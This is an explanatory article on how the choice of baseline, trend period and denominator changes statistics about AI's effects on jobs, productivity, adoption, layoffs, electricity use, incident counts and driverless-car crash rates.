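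In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate of this kind. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have had 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. The shortfall of 1.5 million is 4.5% of the trend figure. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

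The subtitle of *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but the researchers are more careful about the missing jobs. They write that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off, and caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The 1.5 million figure therefore measures how far white-collar employment has fallen below its earlier trend for any reason.

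The assumed trend now extends almost seven years past the data it is based on. If, even without AI, white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before, there would be no shortfall.

A different trend period gives a different answer. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (February 2026) covers finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. These sectors account for about 20% of US employment, about the same share as the white-collar group in the November report, though the definitions may not match exactly. They added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost an average of 191,000 a year over the latest three years. If the 2010–19 pattern had continued, they would have employed 2.3 million more people.

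| Baseline | White-collar jobs compared with it | Date of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Employment at the end of 2019 | about 1.1 million more | early 2026 |
| Peak in November 2022 | about 0.6 million fewer | early 2026 |
| Employment in April 2023 | 0.7 million fewer | late 2026 |
| 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million fewer | late 2026 |
| 2010–19 trend | 2.3 million fewer | early 2026 |

The first row compares employment with an assumed straight-line trend from the end of 2019. At 569,000 jobs a year, that trend would have added 3.4 million jobs over six years. Employment fell 2.3 million short of that, so it grew by 1.1 million. In early 2026, the same employment figures could therefore support a headline about a million extra office jobs or more than two million missing ones.

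The larger estimate is nine months older than the November one, so the two trends differ by more than the published results suggest. If the sectors kept losing 191,000 jobs a year while the trend behind the larger estimate kept adding 569,000, that gap grew by 760,000 a year and reached about 2.9 million by November, nearly twice the estimate published then. The November report used the more cautious trend, which starts in 2005 and includes the 2008–09 recession as well as the expansions on either side, while the trend from 2010 covers only the recovery.

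### The 4.5 million jobs that were missing in 2023

An earlier dispute about the whole US economy shows the danger of projecting a recovery's growth forward. In April 2023, employment was 4.5 million below where it would have been had it kept growing at its average rate from February 2015 to February 2020, and many commentators blamed the pandemic. Hobijn and Şahin (2023), in *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic*, examined the assumptions behind that trend.

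They wrote the number of payroll jobs, J, as a product, which in simplified form is

J = k·(1 − u)·P·N

Here u is the unemployment rate, P is the share of the population in the labour force, N is the population, and k accounts for differences between the two surveys that supply the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of J is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Extending the trend in J therefore also extends the trend in unemployment.

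Unemployment had fallen from 5.7% to 3.5% in the five years before the pandemic, an average of 0.44 percentage points a year. Another 38 months at that pace would have taken it to 2.1%, which Hobijn and Şahin call historically unprecedented. They estimate that each percentage point of unemployment corresponds to about 1.5 million jobs, so assuming that the decline would continue created about 2.1 million missing jobs by itself. Assuming that the strong economy would also have kept drawing people into the labour force brought the total to about 3.5 million. Most of the other missing jobs came from a somewhat faster decline in long-run participation.

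When Hobijn and Şahin instead compared employment with its trend just before the pandemic, without assuming further cyclical improvement, they found a surplus of 1.4 million jobs.

A white-collar trend fitted to 2010–19 has the same weakness. Unemployment was close to 10% in 2010 and below 4% in 2019, so some of the growth in those years came from rehiring people who had lost their jobs in the recession. Slower labour force growth makes the old trends even less plausible. American Action Forum's *The Mystery of the Missing Workers* attributes the slowdown to low fertility, deportations and reduced immigration, and concludes that the economy now needs essentially no job growth to keep unemployment down. Berger's *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026) reports that payroll employment shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, yet unemployment fell to 4.03%, its lowest rate since January 2025.

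A shortage of workers cannot by itself explain why white-collar employment fell while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. That divergence is better evidence of a change specific to office work than the 1.5 million figure, because it does not rely on extending a trend. But it depends on measuring from April 2023, soon after a hiring boom.

### Job postings before and after the boom

The boom distorts counts of job advertisements even more. Quartz (2026) cites the labour analytics firm Revelio Labs, which found that postings for white-collar jobs fell by 35.8% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2025. Postings for software developers and business analysts fell at roughly twice that rate. If white-collar postings were still 56% above normal in early 2023, a 35.8% fall would only have returned them to normal. Quartz also reports that the heads of Meta and Salesforce admitted hiring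 too many people during the pandemic, and that laid-off technology workers had been in their jobs for about two years on average. Both facts suggest that early 2023 was an unusually high starting point.

Some indices avoid the peak by using a base date just before the pandemic. The job site Indeed, for example, sets its postings index at 100 on 1 February 2020. Suppose such an index rises to 160 in 2022 and then falls to 96. Postings are then 40% below their peak but only 4% below their February 2020 level. Hobijn and Şahin note that economists considered the labour market of 2019 and early 2020 "hot", so an index slightly below 100 could mean that employers are advertising at an ordinary rate.

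The November report uses another baseline, the 2021–2026 average. In industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below that average. The average includes the hiring boom, which may make the latest year look worse. It also includes the latest year itself, which makes the gap look smaller. If the latest year is 5% below the average for the full five and a half years, it is about 6% below the average for the rest of the period. The same share was almost unchanged across the broader economy, and that comparison is more informative than the percentage alone.

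### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of AI and employment, uses records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. It groups occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares changes in employment across these groups and by age. Its main starting point is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

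The first version of the paper, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The estimate controlled for shocks to individual firms, so that job cuts across a whole company would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. A later version raised the estimate for young workers to 16%.

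In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reported that the gap had reached 19%. A reader could easily mistake this for a 19% fall in employment. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The gap is

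1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.19

so nearly half of it comes from growth in the comparison group.

The 13% and 19% estimates of the gap aren't comparable, because the 13% estimate controlled for firm-level shocks, whereas the 19% matches the unadjusted employment levels. By the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in a year.

### Replacing one assumption with another

Comparing two groups removes the need to know how either would have grown without AI. Let x be the change in exposed employment that would have happened without AI, and y the same for less exposed employment, both in logarithms. Let A be AI's effect on the exposed group and S its effect on the less exposed group. The measured difference is

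D = (x + A) − (y + S) = A + (x − y) − S

An analyst who extends an old trend has to assume a value for x. Comparing groups can give a correct estimate of A without knowing x or y, as long as the two are equal (economists call this parallel trends) and S is zero. For example, a slowdown in population growth that affects both groups equally cancels out from the comparison.

Comparing the two groups removes the effect of a change only if it affects both equally, and many changes do not. If higher interest rates cut employment by 8% in the exposed group and 3% in the less exposed group, a gap of about five percentage points remains, and the analyst may attribute it to AI.

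The second condition fails if people move between the groups. Suppose each group would have had 100 young workers without AI, but five people who would have become programmers or accountants take less exposed jobs instead. The exposed group then has 95 workers and the less exposed group has 105. Exposed employment is 9.5% below less exposed employment, although it fell by only 5% and total employment did not change. A wide gap is therefore compatible with the first finding listed in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' revised paper, that there is no evidence of widespread job displacement across the economy.

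### Interest rates, the hiring boom and taxes

Three other changes at about the time ChatGPT appeared may have discouraged hiring in technology and other exposed fields. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% in 2023, and the pandemic hiring boom ended. From 2022, a tax change required US companies to spread their deductions for research and software-development costs over at least five years instead of claiming them at once.

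The timing of the slowdown somewhat supports this objection. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, says other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out on November 30 that year, so employers could hardly have changed their hiring because of it before 2023.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they controlled for exposure to interest-rate increases and remote work. It also remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, where the tax change probably mattered most. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap kept widening over the following year.

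In reply to the point about the hiring boom, they say that by November 2022 exposed young workers had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers. The later decline therefore took exposed workers below that position rather than merely reversing a temporary gain. This is a strong answer for the relative gap, but it does not apply to the white-collar total, which peaked that same month.

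They also argue that interest rates are an unlikely explanation because the gap kept widening well after rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it seems. People stay in the 22–25 age group for four years, so a single lasting drop in hiring, whatever its cause, can widen the gap for that long. Suppose everyone enters an occupation at 22, and employers cut hiring by 20% and keep it there. After one year, only the youngest quarter of the group is smaller, so the group's total employment is 5% lower. It is 10% lower after two years, 15% after three and 20% after four.

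The published figures roughly fit that pattern. If a steady shortfall in hiring since November 2022 had opened a 15% gap by July 2025, the gap would have reached about 20% by June 2026, close to the reported 19%. This is only a rough check, because real workers enter at various ages. A gap that kept growing well beyond the end of 2026 would be harder to explain with a single drop in hiring.

The difference between age groups is open to a similar doubt, because any hiring freeze falls mainly on people who do not yet have a job, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find that the adjustment came mostly through reduced hiring. They also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mostly complements workers. This split is stronger evidence of an AI effect than the age difference, because it is not obvious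 why interest rates would produce it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are open about the problems that remain:

- The gap shrinks when they account for education.
- Some of the divergence began before people used generative AI widely.
- The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.
- Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction, but have become more sensitive to the choice of specification.

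The first two are hard to correct for. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a general slump in demand for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But AI may itself have reduced that demand, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect.

If the gap had already been widening by 2% a year before November 2022, continuing at that pace would account for about seven of the 19 points by June 2026. But correcting for the earlier divergence this way assumes that it would have continued, and comparing two groups was supposed to avoid that kind of assumption. Given their reservations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues are right to call their results descriptive patterns rather than causal estimates.

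### Why broader studies find little change

The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) looked for disruption across the whole labour market. It found that the mix of occupations was changing faster than in the past, but not by much, and that the change began before AI was widely used. Measures of exposure to AI did not appear to be related to changes in employment or unemployment. The researchers add in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady over the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) quotes a later Budget Lab report that again found mostly stability "at an economy-wide level".

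These results are consistent with a 19% gap for young workers because the denominators differ. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 workers are in highly exposed jobs and 30 of those 400 are aged 22 to 25. If employment in that younger group falls by 19%, about six jobs disappear and the exposed share of all employment falls from 40.0% to 39.7%. That change would be hard to see in data on the whole workforce, even though it would be serious for recent graduates.

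Studies of job postings are a more direct challenge, because employers would presumably advertise fewer jobs if AI had reduced their need for staff. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) tested whether postings for exposed occupations had fallen disproportionately since late 2022. It found that hiring had slowed overall, but with little sign of a distinct decline caused by AI. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* reports no reduction in postings in industries or firms that had adopted more AI.

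The second result covers only total postings, an important limit that the paper acknowledges. A company that stopped advertising for junior analysts and advertised for salespeople instead would show no change. Firms that adopt AI may also differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring. A fast-growing company might adopt AI early and advertise more jobs than its rivals, even if AI had reduced its need for some workers.

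Together, these studies are evidence against a large effect of AI on total employment during the periods they cover. They do not rule out a substantial effect on young workers in certain occupations, where the evidence is suggestive but depends on the data and the specification. The 1.5 million estimate does not show how much of the shortfall AI caused, because it would be the same if AI had caused all of it or none of it.

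### Missing jobs and extra productivity can be the same gap

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so a shortfall in employment can show up as a productivity gain. If white-collar output had stayed on its old path while employment fell to 31.9 million instead of rising to 33.4 million, output per worker would be 4.7% above its old path (33.4/31.9 = 1.047). An analyst who reports both 1.5 million missing jobs and a 4.7% productivity gain is reporting the same employment gap twice.

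Axios describes this pattern in the white-collar sectors, where output kept growing while employment shrank. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, argues that these sectors have become the main driver of an economy-wide surge in productivity. Output per worker did rise, but this is not independent evidence that AI caused the shortfall in jobs. Companies that overhired in 2021 and 2022 could also have raised output per worker by cutting staff. Axios dates the first round of cuts to 2023 and the search for savings from AI mostly to 2025 and 2026.

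### Productivity from 2019, 2020 and 2022

The pandemic also distorted productivity figures by changing which workers were counted in the denominator. Suppose 80 people each produce $60 of output an hour and 20 people in restaurants and hotels each produce $20. The average is $52. If half of the restaurant and hotel workers lose their jobs, the average rises to $55.56, a gain of nearly 7%, although nobody has become more productive. The average falls back when they return to work.

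Measured US productivity rose sharply in 2020 and fell in 2022, partly for this reason. The table uses invented figures with a similar pattern. Productivity is 100 in late 2019, 105 in late 2020, 103 in late 2022, 110 in late 2025 and 112.2 in late 2026. The last column assumes that productivity would have grown by 1.5% a year without AI.

| Starting point | Average growth per year to late 2026 | Gap from a 1.5% trend in late 2026 |
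|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 1.7% | +1.1% |
| Late 2020 | 1.1% | −2.3% |
| Late 2022 | 2.2% | +2.6% |
| Late 2025 | 2.0% | +0.5% |

All four rows use the same final figure and the same assumed growth rate. Starting in late 2022 more than doubles the apparent AI gain compared with starting in 2019, because 2022 was a low point. Starting in late 2020 turns the gain into a loss. ChatGPT's release is a sensible reason to start in late 2022, but part of the growth since then could be recovery from a bad year.

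Measuring growth from before the pandemic avoids both the spike and the slump, but most of that period came before AI could have had much effect. If AI began to raise productivity only in 2025, averaging over seven years would dilute the gain. Growth over the latest year is the most current measure but also the noisiest, especially while statisticians are still revising output and hours. An analyst can reasonably report all three, as long as nobody treats the difference between any one of them and an old average as AI's contribution.

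RBC's *Frozen job ladder* concludes that it is too early to declare a structural break caused by AI. It notes that labour productivity grew by more than 3% a year as computers and the internet spread, but at an annual rate of only 0.8% in the latest quarter then available. The conclusion is reasonable, but a single quarter is a poor comparison for a rate sustained over years, and one strong quarter would be equally weak evidence of a structural break.

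Even a real acceleration in labour productivity could come from building AI facilities rather than using them. FRED Blog's *Artificial intelligence and aggregate productivity* explains that labour productivity rises when each worker has more capital, such as buildings and equipment. Economists therefore also calculate total factor productivity, which in effect holds capital per worker fixed and so comes closer to measuring the effect of technology. New data centres can raise labour productivity while total factor productivity stays the same or falls, depending on whether output grows faster than the capital stock.

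Comparing industries by exposure to AI is also useful, as long as the analyst compares changes in growth. Suppose productivity grows by 3% a year in exposed industries and 1% in others. If both groups already grew at those rates before AI, the two-point difference is not a sign of AI's effect. If exposed industries used to grow by only 2%, and growth in the others has stayed at 1%, the analyst has one extra point of growth to explain.

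Soto and colleagues made this comparison with official data on output, employment and hours. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed industries (information, finance, and professional and business services), but the trends in the high-, medium- and low-exposure groups had been fairly consistent over time. They warn that exposed industries may have had different trends for reasons unrelated to AI, so even a widening gap would be only early evidence of an effect. They add that productivity gains from earlier general-purpose technologies took years to appear, and that many firms using AI still use it lightly.

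## What adoption, layoffs, energy use and incidents are divided by

At the end of 2025, one survey found that 18% of US firms used AI, and another found that 78% of the US labour force worked at firms that used it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares these figures with one from a third survey, in which 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. Much of the confusion about how widely AI has spread comes from treating these percentages as interchangeable.

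### Firms, employees, workers and adults

The 18% comes from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which counts every firm equally, whether it is a two-person bakery or a national bank. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which questions executives and weights each firm by number of employees. The 41% comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals about their own use of AI.

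Weighting matters because nearly all US firms are small, but most employees work for large ones. The table combines Allen's figures on firm size with the Census survey's rates of AI use up to early October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts those rates by firm size.

| Employees | Share of all firms | Share of all employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
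| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

If every firm with at least 250 employees used AI and no smaller firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% of firms but 56% of employees. The actual rates in the table give 23% of firms and 34% of employees. The 34% is probably too low, because AI use seems to keep rising with firm size within the top group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the employee-weighted rate at 32% for the previous winter, when only about 30% of firms in the top group used AI.

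The working paper also calculates both a firm rate (18%) and an employee-weighted rate (32%) from the same survey answers, so weighting accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Something else must account for the other 46. Allen thought that differences in samples and units of analysis were probably the main cause, but he also listed others: Census respondents may think the question refers only to substantial use, about a tenth of them say they do not know, and executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. The Census comparison suggests that these other causes matter more than Allen supposed.

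Survey estimates of AI adoption varied just as widely before the latest models appeared. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) found rates from 5% to about 40% in surveys of firms and from 20% to 40% in surveys of workers. They attributed part of the spread to measurement, and noted that every survey with data over time showed rapid growth.

### When the question changes

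Rewording a survey question changes the numerator, which can look like a change in adoption. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. When it began asking about AI use in any business function, the rate rose from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026).

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the readings under the new wording, which rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026. Joining the old series to the new one would make adoption appear to have grown almost sevenfold since September 2023, when it was 3.7%. Measuring growth separately under each wording and multiplying the results gives a factor of only about four.

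Worker surveys find that AI use is higher in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms had found the opposite. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) traces the contradiction to a difference in the firm surveys' questions. The main European survey asked about uses such as marketing, while the American one still asked only about production.

In October 2026, after an executive order, the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence or SI" and gave the old term in brackets. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first after it, so the new name has had little visible effect so far.

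### Businesses that were never a sample of all businesses

Some widely quoted adoption rates have an unexpected denominator. St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) opens by stating that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September, but the data cover only customers of Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact rate as 55.9% and reports that the data cover more than 85,000 US businesses. Payments are better evidence than survey answers that a firm uses AI, although they miss free tools and AI features inside other software. However, firms that choose Ramp may differ from other firms, and the Census rate for all employers was less than half as high.

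Benaich also describes a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use at their organisations. More than a third of those respondents worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. This makes the survey a poor guide to AI use in businesses generally, though a fair one for large companies.

The next table compares the main denominators for the end of 2025. The figure for all adults is a rough calculation that assumes 60% of adults have a job.

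| Numerator | Denominator | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | All firms with employees | 18% | How many businesses have adopted AI? |
| Employees of firms using AI | All employees | 32% or 78%, depending on the survey | How many people work where someone uses AI? |
| People using generative AI for work | All workers | 41% | How many workers use it themselves? |
| People using generative AI for work | All adults | about 25% | How much of the adult population uses it for work? |

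Allen also reports that about half of the population used generative AI outside work. Adding that rate to the 41% would count many people twice.

### Any use and daily use

All of these rates count someone who asked a chatbot one question the same as someone who works with AI all day. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for work at all, 35.2% had used it in the previous week and 12% had used it every day. Dividing the daily users by all users instead of all workers gives 29%. Another survey that Allen cites found that 33% of users used it daily. So "a third of users use it daily" and "an eighth of workers use it daily" are consistent, though the first sounds like much heavier use.

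AI use looks lighter still when measured in hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4% of a 40-hour week. Use within firms is often narrow too. The Census working paper found that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in its survey.

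A software company estimating how many customers it could still win needs to know the share of firms that use AI. An economist looking for an effect on national productivity should care much more about hours of use and the kind of work involved, because a firm that drafts one newsletter a month with AI counts as an adopter even though that use adds almost nothing to output.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

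Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that US employers announce and the reasons they give. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports the firm's count of cuts attributed to AI by mid-2026, which was 24% of all cuts announced. By the end of November the count was 142,393, or 21%, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The count rose by about a quarter but the share fell, because employers blamed AI for a smaller share of the cuts they announced after mid-year.

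The official denominator is far larger. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), citing the Bureau of Labor Statistics, puts layoffs and discharges at 1.6 million that month. Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the layoff rate held steady in October. At 1.6 million a month, the first 11 months of 2026 would have had about 17.6 million layoffs. The last row of the table uses a round figure for US payroll employment.

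| Denominator | AI-attributed cuts, January to November 2026 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts (692,510) | 21% | How often do employers announcing cuts give AI as the reason? |
| All layoffs and discharges (about 17.6 million) | 0.8% | How large are these cuts beside all layoffs? |
| All payroll jobs (about 160 million) | 0.09% | How large are they beside total employment? |

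The second row compares only size, because the two sources count different events. Challenger counts planned layoffs, some of which take years to carry out. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) mentions Procter & Gamble's plan to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. The official survey counts people who lost their jobs in a given month, including those at small firms that never announce layoffs.

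Announced cuts of every kind equal only about 4% of official layoffs, so the true share due to AI could be well above 0.8%. If AI also caused 21% of the unannounced layoffs, 3.6 million people would have lost their jobs because of it. Nobody has evidence for a number that large, but Challenger's count can't rule it out because it doesn't cover the other 96% of layoffs. Employers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because investors like to hear about automation, or avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity.

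#### A falling total and a rising share

AI's share of announced job cuts has grown faster than the number of cuts attributed to it. The number attributed to AI in January to November 2026 was 160% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 54,800 in the same months of 2025. That was 4.7% of the 1,170,821 cuts employers announced in those months of 2025. AI's share has since risen 4.4-fold, while the number attributed to it has risen only 2.6-fold, because the denominator, total announced cuts, fell by 41%.

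The drop in government job cuts accounts for more than half of that fall. Blumenfeld reports that these cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, which implies close to 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Excluding government from both years, AI's share of job cuts rose from about 6% to 21%, or 3.4-fold. This comparison is better for studying private employers, because the large number of government cuts in 2025 made AI look less important that year than it was.

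Monthly figures are more erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 announced cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times October's number. These made up 28% of the month's announced cuts, compared with less than 3% in October. A few large plans can produce such a jump. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told reporters that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now giving AI as a reason for cuts. This spread to other industries may matter more than the monthly count.

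#### Two per cent of which firms?

The Census Bureau has also asked businesses how AI affected their employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.0% reported a decrease, 2.3% an increase and 95.7% no change.

The previous round suggests that these are shares of the firms that used AI, although they look like shares of all firms. Two years earlier, 2.6% reported a decrease in headcount and 2.8% an increase, a total of 5.4%, when only about 5% of firms used AI. Unless practically every user had changed its headcount, those must have been shares of firms that used AI. If the latest round used the same denominator, AI reduced employment at 2% of the 18% of firms that used it, which is 0.36% of all firms, or about one in 280.

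Neither percentage shows how many jobs disappeared, because a firm that cut one post counts as much as a firm that cut 10,000. Layoff counts miss any effect of AI that comes through slower hiring, whatever the denominator.

### Electricity per prompt, per country and per unit of growth

In August 2025, Google published an estimate that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in a minute and a half. The paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, also gave a figure of 0.10 watt-hours for the same prompt, which covers only the AI chips while they are working. The 0.24 figure also includes the ordinary processors and memory beside them, machines kept idle in case demand rises, and cooling and other overheads.

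The larger figure is fairer for a company that has to keep spare machines running, but it leaves out the electricity used to train the model, run the networks that carry the prompt and power the user's device. It is also a median. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and the other ten, which require long reasoning, use 10 watt-hours each. The median is 0.2 watt-hours but the mean is 1.18, and only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts. The median text prompt is even less representative of an agent that works on a task for hours.

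Google reported that the median prompt's energy use had fallen 33-fold in a year. Total use is

total electricity = number of prompts × mean electricity per prompt

so a 33-fold fall in the mean would still leave the total 50% higher if people sent 50 times as many prompts. Google did not publish its number of prompts, so outsiders cannot calculate the total for Gemini. The company's environmental report put the electricity use of all its data centres at 30.8 terawatt-hours in 2024, 27% more than the year before. That includes search, video and email as well as AI, and it covers a slightly earlier period than the 33-fold fall, but efficiency per prompt was plainly not reducing Google's demand for power.

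A billion median prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 terawatt-hours a year, or 0.3% of that total. Someone worried about the energy used by asking a chatbot for a recipe can reasonably use the per-prompt figure, but it is of little use to a grid operator, who also has to supply power for training runs, long tasks and idle machines.

#### Shares of national and world demand

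The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. Like Google's total, this figure includes every kind of computing. The table combines the IEA's figures with national figures from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory for the United States and from the Central Statistics Office for Ireland.

| Denominator | Data centres' share |
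|---|---|
| World electricity use, 2024 | 1.5% |
| US electricity use, 2023 | 4.4% |
| Irish metered electricity use, 2024 | 22% |
| Growth in world electricity use to 2030 (IEA projection) | less than 10% |
| Growth in US electricity use to 2030 (IEA projection) | nearly half |

The world figure is the right one for judging the effect on the climate, because carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a power station emits it. Ireland's figure is more useful to an Irish energy minister, because electricity is expensive to move far and Ireland has to build its own power stations and lines.

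As with GDP, data centres account for a larger share of the growth in electricity demand than of the total. The difference is greatest in the United States, where demand had barely risen for more than a decade before the boom. Data centres can account for nearly half of the growth there and still use a modest share of the country's power in 2030. Worldwide, they account for less than a tenth of the growth because factories, air conditioners and electric cars add so much demand. The IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than double the 2024 level but still just under 3% of the world total.

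A company planning new power stations needs the growth figure, because existing stations already serve existing demand. A headline that shortened "data centres drive half of demand growth" to "data centres drive half of demand" would be false.

### Incidents without a known amount of use

Safety statistics often have no denominator at all. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, for 2024. That was 56% more than in 2023. The number of reports depends on three quantities:

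reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × chance that someone reports an incident

Reports of AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, because each use is more likely to cause an incident, or because each incident is more likely to be reported. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If total AI use also tripled and the chance of an incident being reported stayed the same, a 56% rise in reports would mean that incidents per use had fallen by 48%. If use grew by only 20%, incidents per use would have risen by 30%.

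Dividing incidents by ChatGPT's users is misleading because the database also covers other uses of AI, including deepfakes, face recognition and cars. Each kind of incident needs its own measure of exposure, such as miles driven for cars or searches for face recognition. A fraud victim may never have used AI, so a rate per user would leave out people who are at risk. Without a measure of exposure, a count still shows what kinds of harm occur, and regulators can use it to spot new ones. But it can't show whether the technology is becoming safer or which of two products is more dangerous, since the more popular product will usually have more incidents.

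Press attention affects what share of AI incidents get reported. Journalists may report a chatbot's bad advice when chatbots are new and ignore the same advice two years later, or they may start looking for such cases after a prominent lawsuit. Dividing the number of reported incidents by use does not correct for these changes in coverage.

Companies can measure exposure because they see every conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was 1.2 million people a week. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts, including implicit ones. The rate per message suits engineers testing how often the model has to respond to such messages, while a health service estimating how many people might need help would start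 from the 1.2 million. None of these figures measures how often ChatGPT caused or prevented harm, because many of those people would have been in distress without it.

### Driverless cars and the drivers they are compared with

Driverless cars have better exposure data than almost any other AI product, because companies record the miles. It is harder to find the right human crash rate for comparison. In December 2023, researchers at Waymo, Google's sister company, released the first version of a study of 7.1 million driverless miles, in which they compared two kinds of crash.

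| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to police | 2.1 | 4.85 | 57% |
| Causing any injury | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% |

Both results favour Waymo. The second is more impressive but rests on only about three injury crashes. Including every minor scrape would instead make the comparison unfair to Waymo. Federal rules require driverless-car companies to report small collisions, whereas the US road-safety regulator estimates that police never hear of 60% of human drivers' crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone.

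Researchers can adjust the human crash rate for missing reports, but that choice also affects the result. If the true human rate is 2.78 injury crashes per million miles and police miss 32% of them, police records will show a rate of 1.89. Against that lower rate, Waymo's reduction would be 78% instead of 85%.

The comparison also depends on which roads are counted. Waymo's passenger service ran mainly on city streets at the time, so its researchers left motorways out of the human figures. That was reasonable, because human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on motorways, and a national average for all roads would have held Waymo to a lower crash rate than human drivers achieve on the same streets. Even within a city, a robotaxi that spends most of its time downtown meets more pedestrians per mile than the average car.

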